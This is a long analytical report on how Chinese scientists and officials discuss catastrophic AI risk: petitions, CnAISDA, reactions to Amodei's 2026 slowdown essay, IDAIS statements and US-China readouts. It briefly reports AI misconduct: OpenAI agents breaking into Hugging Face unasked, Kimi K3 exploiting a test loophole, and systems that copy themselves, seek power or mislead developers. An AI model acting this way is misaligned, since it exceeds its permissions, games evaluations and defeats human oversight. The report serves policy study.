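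TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) counted more than 370 signatures on the extinction statement at its release, so the three Chinese researchers made up under 1%. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Yao and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu who is now at Tsinghua, as signatories of the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement. Zeng told the Sanders panel that he and Xue had also backed it. The institute lists an executive called Peng Zhang, probably the head of Zhipu. The 2025 statement collected almost 65,000 signatures within weeks, so many more Chinese signatories may have gone unreported.

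Zhou Bowen, Zhang Bo and Zhou Zhihua don't appear among the reported names on any of the three petitions. They may have been afraid to sign a foreign petition, but fear can't be the whole explanation. Huang, Zeng and Xue signed, though they had as much to lose as most of the people who didn't. Huang held a senior post at a state-backed laboratory at the time, and Zeng and Xue have both sat on a government advisory committee.

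Personal contacts probably explain more. American organisations wrote all three texts in English and presumably approached people they knew. Of the six Chinese signatories named on the two later statements, four work at Tsinghua, which has unusually strong foreign links. Yao and Zhang Yaqin also helped found IDAIS, where Chinese and Western scientists meet. Contacts aren't enough on their own, though, since Zhou Bowen spent over a decade at IBM in the United States and isn't among the named signatories.

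Some scientists probably disagreed with the texts. Before ChatGPT, Zhang Bo described AI's flaws as an immediate worry rather than a long-term one. Zhou Bowen could believe in his 45-degree rule without seeing a need for a halt.

Others may not have cared. The forum post *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, written when Baidu's chatbot was new, dismissed an official Chinese statement on AI as public relations that nobody in the country was discussing. According to the post, people were talking about how badly the chatbot compared with ChatGPT. This is one person's impression, and it no longer describes scientists well, though it could still be true of many engineers.

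Westerners can also read too much into the signatures. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) treats that conclusion with caution. The signatures support Clark's claim for a small, internationally connected group of scientists, but they are very little evidence of what other Chinese scientists or the government think.

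### How scientists built CnAISDA

Some of the same people created the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. Britain and the United States announced the first such institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Chinese scientists then began looking for a way to set up their own, according to Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews.

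At a Beijing conference in June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute, and several Chinese panellists welcomed it. The Third Plenum's clause on AI oversight followed a month later, and some took it as encouragement. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up rival institutes, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a national one. When the international network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, China was not a member. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) suggests that this was at least partly because China had no national institute.

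The scientists' solution suited several interests. CnAISDA is a coalition of eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua, Peking University, and Huang's and Zhou Bowen's laboratories, so the government didn't have to choose among them. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, mainly promotes industry and has done little on AI. Singer and colleagues think it may be there to represent development. The association speaks for China abroad but doesn't test models, so it places no burden on Chinese companies. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out that the association had no staff or budget of its own in 2025.

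Its name was a compromise too. The Chinese name translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", while the usual English name puts safety before development and drops "research". Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. This is plausible, although Tsinghua's English account of the launch uses both orders on the same page.

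February 2025 is the best date for CnAISDA's public founding. DigiChina found its website online by February 6, and the founders launched it in Paris on February 11. MIRI gives June 2025, which can't be right. It may have taken that date from the study by Singer and colleagues, which it cites and which was published on June 16. The idea was older than the launch, since Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations in September 2024 that mentioned a network of almost the same name, and a website using the Chinese name existed by that month.

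The government's reasons for agreeing are harder to establish. In its account, Tsinghua says that CnAISDA has official support but doesn't name a ministry. Singer and colleagues believe that the scientists are genuinely worried about catastrophe, but that the government mostly wanted a place in international discussions. National interest was certainly part of the presentation. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua, introduced the association to English-speaking readers in a South China Morning Post article, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*. She ended by defending open-source models, in which Chinese companies are strong, against a Canadian scientist's warnings.

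CnAISDA was still active in July 2026. It organised a closed-door discussion in Shanghai on testing advanced AI and protecting critical infrastructure, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

### What almost none of them says

In these statements, none of the seven has called for China to slow down while other countries carry on. Zhou Zhihua came closest in 2018, but he was addressing researchers in general, before governments were racing. Zeng's call in the *People's Daily* to go slightly slower wasn't addressed to China alone. The 2025 statement is a call for everyone to stop. Xue mentioned a pause without recommending one, and he told the Sanders panel that it was inaccurate to say the United States and China were in an AI race.

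The official line rules out a unilateral slowdown, but Chinese scientists may also think it is a bad idea. The Center for International Security and Strategy, Fu's institute at Tsinghua, argues that no major power wants to fall behind and that one country can't manage the most serious risks alone. Western scientists who want a pause also usually ask for a joint one. Chinese scientists' silence about a unilateral slowdown is therefore weak evidence that they are hiding an opinion.

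The silence about the Party's own use of AI is harder to explain innocently. These scientists know the Western literature on the dangers of AI-enabled repression, and they sign statements with some of the people who wrote it. Zeng did tell the Security Council that AI shouldn't be used to create disinformation for political purposes, but he named no country. Self-censorship is the most likely reason that none of the seven raises the Party's use of AI, though some may approve of it and others may consider politics outside their field.

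The initiative that CnAISDA presented in Paris differs slightly between its English and Chinese versions, both of which Singer and colleagues reprint. Both versions refer to AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks" to humans. The English version also calls for joint efforts against "the manipulation of public opinion and disinformation", where the Chinese version mentions only the production and spread of false information.

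## What happened when American AI leaders asked China to slow down?

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed slowing the development of the most advanced AI, eventually with China's cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX backed him. Within two days, the *Global Times* and China's foreign ministry had condemned their remarks. Yet on the day the ministry replied, Chinese regulators published a warning about much the same danger.

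### The American warnings

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026), a post in a personal newsletter, names Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, as one who agreed. The *Global Times* relayed these fears to Chinese readers on September 10.

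Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), followed two days later. Puel (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that in January Amodei had thought it impossible to slow AI down, because autocracies would carry on regardless. He wrote that he had changed his mind because recursive self-improvement was now speeding up progress, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months.

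He proposed three steps. Each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He added that the steps need not happen strictly in that order, and that limiting the pace did not mean halting model training.

### Cooperation and chip controls

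Amodei addressed the third step to the United States and other democratic governments, so he was not strictly asking Beijing for anything. He wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China" but that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes him advising Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. He thought such measures, done well, would slow China enough to widen America's lead significantly over three to five years.

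An example with invented numbers shows why he combined the two. Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead and take six extra months to work on safety. If Chinese companies don't slow down, the lead shrinks to six months. China could preserve the 12-month lead by agreeing to slow down too, or the United States could try to preserve it by withholding chips. From Beijing's perspective, China would either slow down voluntarily or be forced to.

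Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called the argument contradictory in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), because Amodei wanted China's help while trying to hold it back. The two aims are consistent if one believes, as Amodei does, that an American lead makes the world safer, but a Chinese official has no reason to believe that.

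### The replies from Beijing

The *Global Times* responded on September 13. Its Chinese commentary, which *Beijing Daily* reposted, was headlined 瞄准中国AI！美国"科技右翼"端出冷战剧本 ("Taking aim at Chinese AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script"). The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reported that the newspaper called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in English. The commentators wrote that Amodei wanted to cut off China's supplies and widen the gap before discussing slowing down together.

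But they agreed that rapid progress had brought safety risks and a crisis of technology slipping out of control, which they called 全人类共同面临的全球性难题 ("a global problem that all humanity faces"). They also argued against Amodei that cutting China out of the AI industry would make loss of control more likely.

Guo Jiakun replied for the foreign ministry the next day. In the English version, he told reporters that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Instead of "fearmongering", the Chinese text carried by Xinhua and Legal Daily has 散播各种威胁叙事 ("spreading all kinds of threat narratives"). "Fearmongering" covers any exaggerated fear, including fear of extinction, while the Chinese phrase is closer to the ministry's long-standing complaint about people who portray China as a threat.

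According to the Russian news agency Sputnik, a reporter asked Guo about both the call to slow down and the claim that China's advantage in AI could endanger American national security. Legal Daily mentioned only the national security claim. Foreign journalists understood Guo's reply in different ways. Associated Press editors summarised it as an attack on Amodei's warning about Chinese-developed AI. In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke took it as a rebuff to fears that AI would destroy humanity.

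### Why Beijing suspected containment

The suspicion predated the essay. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, September 10, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks with the United States could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. The two governments had just said they would resume official talks on AI after a two-year break.

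The US government had already justified blacklists and export controls by citing "national security", and Thorbecke thinks Chinese officials feared it would use "AI safety" in the same way. On September 8, the day Coxon resigned, three American agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. China's Ministry of Commerce responded within a day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). Amodei then published a safety plan that included a crackdown on distillation, so anyone who already believed Yuyuan Tantian would have taken the plan as confirmation.

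Many Americans also doubted Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in his own company. Both made these criticisms without pressure from the Party, which is a reason not to assume that Chinese critics were merely following instructions.

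### Did Beijing reject the danger or the terms?

Experts told the Guardian that Beijing had rejected Amodei's approach but not his concerns, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). One of them, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government.

The *Global Times* provides good evidence for this view. It relayed the extinction warnings on September 10 and attacked Amodei on September 13, and the main thing he had added to those warnings was a plan to restrict China. The *People's Daily* had also let Zeng Yi explain the fears behind the October 2025 call for a halt to superintelligence, a call that was not tied to chip controls.

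China's security minister had warned of AI's dangers that same weekend (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). The regulators' new framework is stronger evidence, because it covers the process that worried Amodei most. It describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about whether this could exceed human control (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*).

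Beijing wouldn't necessarily slow down on fairer terms. Guo didn't propose an alternative, such as a joint slowdown without chip controls, though a spokesman wouldn't normally do so at a press conference. The American government hadn't proposed one either, and President Trump had said only the day before that "whoever wins AI, wins". But China's official line already ruled out a general slowdown, and Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told the Guardian that Beijing saw AI as a "core sovereignty capability" it wouldn't put at risk. Most likely, the ministry was rejecting the terms without commenting on the danger, and it would probably have rejected the slowdown itself too.

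### How a label can silence people

After the replies, Chinese scientists who agreed with Amodei could still find most of his argument in official Chinese texts, but not his proposed remedy.

| Point | Amodei's essay | Chinese official texts |
|---|---|---|
| AI is speeding up its own development | Recursive self-improvement has begun across the industry | The 2026 framework describes a "self-accelerating trend" |
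| People could lose control | It "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems" | The framework calls for vigilance; Xi asks for AI to stay under human control |
| Countries should cooperate | Democracies should try to coordinate with authoritarian governments | Xi and Guo ask for joint global governance |
| Companies should slow down | Yes | None of the official texts proposes it |
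| America should deny China advanced chips | Yes | Chen Yixin lists export controls among the risks China faces |

A Chinese scientist who calls for a slowdown is therefore repeating the part of the argument that comes only from abroad. Colleagues may wonder whether she also supports the chip controls that came with it.

This can silence people without any order from above. Suppose a laboratory has 100 scientists, and their superiors would consider five of them too friendly to the United States. At first, 20 of the other 95 say that AI should slow down, and so does one of the five. A superior who hears the remark has a 1 in 21 chance of having found one of the five, about the same as if he had picked at random.

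Then newspapers call the idea an American tactic, and 18 of the 20 stop saying it to avoid being misunderstood. Three people still say it, including the one from the group of five, so the chance that a speaker belongs to that group is now 1 in 3. The remark has become suspicious because most of the people nobody suspected have stopped making it. The remaining two of the 20 now have more reason to stop too.

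Scientists can get around part of the problem by changing their vocabulary. Someone worried about recursive self-improvement can quote the framework on the "self-accelerating trend" without mentioning Amodei. Thorbecke cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that many Westerners underestimate how far along China is in this kind of research, partly because its researchers use different terms for it. An outsider who searches only for the American terms could wrongly conclude that Chinese researchers aren't discussing the subject.

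### What Chinese experts said

Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, told the *Global Times* that Amodei wanted to protect his company from cheap Chinese open-source models. She was commenting on his motives, not on whether AI is dangerous, and her institute regularly works with foreigners on AI safety. Liu Shaoshan, who runs a robotics programme in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, said technology companies gain from making AI seem more powerful and dangerous than it is. He also said people should take long-term risks seriously, though the newspaper didn't explain which risks he meant.

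Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks Americans were debating. Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks", he said, according to a Reuters report that Thorbecke quotes. Xu acknowledged the need for balance, but he used the risks as a reason to go faster, which fits the official line and suits a company that sells AI chips. He may also sincerely think that weaker models cause fewer frightening incidents. Thorbecke's counterexample is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which exploited a loophole in its test environment, according to the American company Frontier Security.

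DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put his name to a technical paper warning that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". Such a warning is probably safer for a Chinese executive than a comment on Amodei, because it describes an engineering problem and doesn't take sides between countries.

It is unclear how Andrew Yao, Zeng Yi, Xue Lan and other signatories of earlier warnings reacted. None of them is among the three critics the *Global Times* quoted on Amodei's motives, but the newspaper was collecting criticism of him and had little reason to seek out people who might sympathise. If a signatory declined to comment, or repeated the earlier warnings in an unreported lecture, outsiders wouldn't know.

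The most revealing remarks came from a less senior researcher, Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, in a September 13 blog post described in Irene Zhang's ChinaTalk article *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026). Liu expected AI to match his own specialist programming within a year. He wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped. He feared that a few companies would control the best AI, and he compared Anthropic winning the race to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first.

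Liu evidently felt free to describe AI development as a self-destructive race, although he was writing about lost work and concentrated power, not extinction. His post was still on WeChat five days later, and the state-owned outlet Yicai had covered it sympathetically. But he was also attacking an American company, so his case doesn't show that a Chinese researcher could have defended Amodei as safely.

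Much of the anger seems to have been sincere. Zhang found overwhelming support for Liu on sites where Chinese engineers gather. At a conference in Seoul that summer, before the dispute, she had told a Chinese acquaintance who works around AI that Amodei wants democracies to dominate the technology, and the acquaintance was baffled that there was no other motive. Others may not share the fear. The New York Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible.

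The public record would look much the same whether every Chinese expert distrusted Amodei or a third of them privately agreed with him but thought it unwise to say so. Liu's post contains one open admission of self-censorship, but on a different subject. After writing that AI might lead society towards communism, with higher living standards for everyone, he broke off because he worried that the censors would block the post.

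## What do joint statements with foreigners show?

Joint statements with foreigners show what Chinese scientists and officials could safely sign, which may be stronger or weaker than what they believe. Chinese scientists have signed a warning of "existential risks to humanity". Chinese officials have signed a statement that refers to catastrophic harm only once, at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. In talks with the United States, they have preferred to say that humans should stay in control of AI.

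### How a joint statement is made

The best-known statements by scientists come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell convened the first meeting in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the meetings, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to its page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

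The organisers choose whom to invite, and presumably approach people who are likely to agree with one another. The participants then write the text together. At the latest meeting, in London in April 2026, they drafted and signed their statement within three days, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

Chinese participants normally need their employer's approval for such a trip, but no public account shows whether anyone in China also reviews the draft. Several offices would have little time to read it in three days. Signatories therefore probably judge for themselves what will be acceptable at home, though some could check with a superior first.

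Chinese signatories usually sign as individuals. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which Yao and Zeng Yi both signed, lists affiliations "for identification only". Yao's signature doesn't commit Tsinghua University, let alone the Chinese government.

Readers can learn little about any one signatory's views from the final text of a joint statement, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose five scientists are drafting a statement, and each has a limit on how strong a warning she can sign, from 0 (AI is harmless) to 10 (AI will probably kill everyone). Their limits are 9, 8, 8, 6 and 4. If the organisers want all five names, the warning can't be stronger than 4. If they do without the scientist whose limit is 4, it can reach 6. That scientist may privately rate the danger at 9 but have a nervous employer, while one of those who signed may privately rate it at 3 but value being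 on a list with Turing Award winners.

Zhou Bowen, for example, attended the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, and his laboratory helped to host it, but his name is missing from the resulting statement. Two of the laboratory's researchers signed, as did two employees of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. Zhou may have felt that a laboratory director couldn't sign, objected to a sentence, or left early. The lists of signatories also contain mistakes. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* leaves Zhang Yaqin off the 2024 Venice statement, while the organisers' other page includes him.

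### The IDAIS statements, 2023 to 2026

The last column of the table counts people at institutions in China and leaves out Chinese scientists who work abroad.

| Meeting | Main demands | Danger described | Chinese signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance | "unacceptable risks to humanity" | 4 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines; registration of large models and training runs | "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" | 13 |
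| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states; proof of safety before deployment; research on verification | "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity" | 11 or 12 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety tests; red lines that outsiders can verify; systems that are safe by design | Some systems already undermine their creators' control | 15 |
| London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Attacks causing "mass casualties"; loss of control as a later risk | At least 2 |

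The Beijing statement is the strongest on the danger. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
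- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The signatories also asked AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They included Huang Tiejun, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance.

Signing didn't bind the signatories to anything. Zhipu's plan for a self-training model, for example, comes close to the first red line, although the company could cite the exception for human approval. AI systems have also moved closer to the fourth line. The London statement describes systems that can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser.

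The scientists weren't defying the government when they signed. On the second day in Beijing they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers. The organisers had reason to describe the meeting favourably, but the officials did attend, and Hi-Network's *Western and Chinese researchers identify red lines to prevent AI existential risks* described their attendance as a sign of tacit support. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. She probably understands the limits of the official line better than most of the scientists, and would be unlikely to sign a text that her old ministry strongly opposed.

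The Shanghai statement moved from future dangers to present ones, saying that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Yao sounded more optimistic in the Chinese press a few days later. In Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, he said that nobody could predict the changes AI would bring, but that people could enjoy a better life if safety governance was done well.

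The London statement is narrower. It is mostly about terrorists, criminals and lone individuals, and mentions loss of control only near the end, as one of "the broader set of risks ahead". One likely reason for this focus is recent progress in AI hacking, and governments that distrust each other may also find it easier to discuss a common enemy. The focus may have come from the Western side. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Sheehan suggested that people in China had been more sceptical than Americans about terrorists using AI. Julian Gewirtz, who directed China policy at the White House under President Biden, disagreed.

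The London signatories want governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write this into a legal agreement. They call such delays particularly important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall. This demand would be expensive for Chinese companies, because they are strong in open-weight models. It still appears in the Chinese translation, which Tsinghua published on its own website in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society").

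The two versions differ on the stakes. The English version refers to "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the Chinese version refers to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The Chinese figure is lower for money but higher for deaths, so the difference looks like a translation error rather than an attempt to soften the message.

### Where the Venice statement went beyond the official line

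IDAIS's Venice meeting ended on September 8, 2024, two months after the Third Plenum and in the same month that Chinese regulators published the first AI Safety Governance Framework. The meeting's statement is IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024).

| Point | Venice statement | Chinese official texts, July to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity | The framework describes AI that obtains resources, copies itself, seeks power and competes with humans for control |
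| Limits on development | In the longer term, an international regime to prevent models that could pose global catastrophic risks | None; the plenum asks for oversight systems |
| Permission | States could require experts to approve a safety case before further training or deployment | Companies file with the CAC before a public launch; models for research or internal use are exempt |
| Inspection | Independent auditors see a developer's staff, systems and records | The framework is guidance without legal force |
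| Checks between countries | States may one day verify each other's claims, possibly through mechanisms on AI chips | No equivalent |

The two sides describe the danger in similar terms, though the framework is more vivid about how a system might escape and the scientists are blunter about the consequences. The Beijing statement, which the scientists presented to officials six months before the framework appeared, had already made it a red line for an AI system to copy itself or seek power. The framework may have borrowed these ideas from the scientists, or both may have drawn on the same international research.

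The signatories proposed remedies that went well beyond the official line. They wanted experts to be able to make a laboratory stop training a model, and states to be able to check one another's claims about large training runs. A Chinese official who agreed to such checks would be letting foreigners inspect a technology that the Party treats as a national priority.

The scientists protected themselves by addressing all states equally. They asked governments to treat AI safety as an area of cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition". They didn't name any country, criticise export controls or ask China to act first. A Chinese signatory could therefore support an international ban on the most dangerous models without proposing that China slow down alone.

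### Track 2 dialogues and their rules

Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1, talks that mix officials and private experts Track 1.5, and talks among only private experts Track 2. The Track 2 label is a little misleading in China, where many of the private experts work for state universities or advise the government.

Organisers often apply the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. In December 2024, Concordia AI followed this rule for a closed-door workshop in Singapore with more than 20 specialists from over six countries. The published summary reflects "some common views", and the organisers warned readers not to assume that every participant endorsed all of it. Such a summary reveals even less about individuals than a signed statement, because nobody had to agree to the wording.

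The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began a Track 2 dialogue on AI and international security in October 2019. CISS counted 14 rounds by August 2026. The dialogue continued through the pandemic, several rounds of American chip controls and two changes of US president, so Chinese officials evidently considered it worth keeping.

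The organisers have published little about what participants said in those rounds. Fu Ying and John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings, described the early discussions in *Noema* magazine in December 2020. The topics included human oversight of AI-enabled weapons and targets that such weapons should never attack. In 2024 the participants released a glossary of AI terms, which helps with ambiguous words such as *anquan*. Neither publication attributes opinions on extinction to anyone.

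Participants in closed talks may still learn a good deal. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that Americans can't simply take Chinese officials at their word when they say they take a risk "very seriously". But a conversation often makes clear whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards. This is evidence of competence more than of fear, and very little of it reaches the public.

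### Bletchley and Seoul

China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 alongside 27 other countries and the European Union. The declaration says the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and mentions problems in controlling AI and aligning it with human intentions. Some press reports exaggerated this. An article in Today in the Markets, for instance, said the countries had agreed to tackle "existential risks", a term the declaration doesn't use.

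The British hosts wrote most of the text and needed dozens of governments to agree to it. China had strong reasons to attend, so its signature mainly shows that its officials were willing to accept the word "catastrophic". The summit seems to have mattered more for its effect within China. Singer and colleagues argue that prominent Chinese figures attending such events helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject there, although one that ranked below economic growth.

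At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to define the limits above which they would consider a risk intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits.

On paper, this is a stronger promise than the Chinese government has ever made to foreigners about advanced AI, because it includes a condition under which development would stop. But the company chooses the limits, and nobody can enforce them. The other big Chinese developers may have disagreed with the commitments, or the British and South Korean organisers may not have asked them to sign. Seven months later, many of them signed the Chinese safety pledge described earlier, so they weren't opposed to pledges in general.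 The Chinese government didn't sign the ministers' statement in Seoul.

### From Geneva to Lima

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. They issued no joint statement, and their separate summaries of the meeting emphasised different complaints. The White House said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said that China had taken a stern position on American restrictions, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

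Gewirtz told ChinaTalk that Beijing at first gave the Biden administration the "cold shoulder" when it wanted AI on the leaders' agenda. Chinese officials disliked the export controls and saw little reason to talk in the middle of a competition. They changed their minds, he said, when they realised that the world expected the two strongest countries to show leadership and that talking had little downside. If he is right, China's willingness to discuss AI safety is weak evidence of how much its leaders feared AI.

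The talks led to one concrete agreement. At their meeting in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published the statement, and the Chinese summary of the meeting included a similar one. The agreement is clear but narrow, since neither country was known to be planning to hand that decision to a machine.

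### The September 2026 readouts

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin a new government dialogue on AI. They named it and set a date for it when Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25. The White House published its fact sheet late on the last evening of the visit. Beijing didn't immediately comment, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), but Xinhua published China's list of results the next day as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The American wording below comes from Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), which quotes the fact sheet.

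| Subject | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" and not "artificial intelligence" | No such agreement; the list says "AI" throughout |
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
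| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The sentences match so closely that the two sides must have negotiated them together. The main difference is the new name. Prokerala reports that Trump wanted it because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake". But in Chinese the literal translation, *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能), is also a term for the superhuman systems that Zeng Yi and others warn about. Chinese officials may have accepted the phrase in English but avoided it in their own list so that nobody would think they were negotiating about such systems. Someone who read only the fact sheet could easily make that mistake.

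Neither text names a catastrophe or mentions loss of control. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither defines an incident. It is therefore unclear what either government would have to report. According to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the Americans had earlier proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. That system would cover a cyberattack, but might not cover a model that deceived its developers inside a laboratory.

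Xi was a little more specific in the talks themselves. According to a Chinese-language report by the Russian news agency Sputnik, he said the two countries should play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other. He also asked them to work together to prevent the abuse of AI and to keep it under human control. He thus combined a complaint about American restrictions with a safety message, as Chinese officials had done in Geneva.

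### The November agreement that nobody wrote down

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Their accounts of that meeting have less in common than the September texts did, partly because Trump and his officials described the results in spoken remarks.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Shared limits on AI | Trump said that some "joint guardrails" were needed and gave no details | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" |
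| International rules | Trump opposed global regulation of AI | Xi asked the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks |
| Military decisions | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both leaders wanted humans involved | Nothing in writing |

*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) is the source for Trump's and Xi's positions on international rules. The two phrases on shared limits come from a December column by Catherine Thorbecke.

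Bessent announced the military agreement the next day in a CNBC interview. He called it very important, but Voice of America found that it appeared in no written statement released after the talks. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

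These would be very different promises. The first would cover a drone that chooses its own target, while the third might require only that a general approve the campaign in which the drone flies. Governments negotiate written texts to settle questions like this.

Xi may have agreed to something specific that China preferred not to publish. Or he may have repeated his usual phrase about human control, which Bessent then applied to the military. The second explanation seems more likely, because the phrase was in China's account and the two governments had published a similar sentence about nuclear weapons in 2024. Until Beijing confirms the agreement, an American official's account of it is not evidence of what China has promised.

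### Have scientists signed stronger words than officials?

The signed texts support this claim. The strongest word Chinese officials accepted for AI's dangers in these texts is "catastrophic", at Bletchley. Four months later, scientists signed a statement that used "existential". Officials also signed nothing like the red lines or the demand that experts approve further training.

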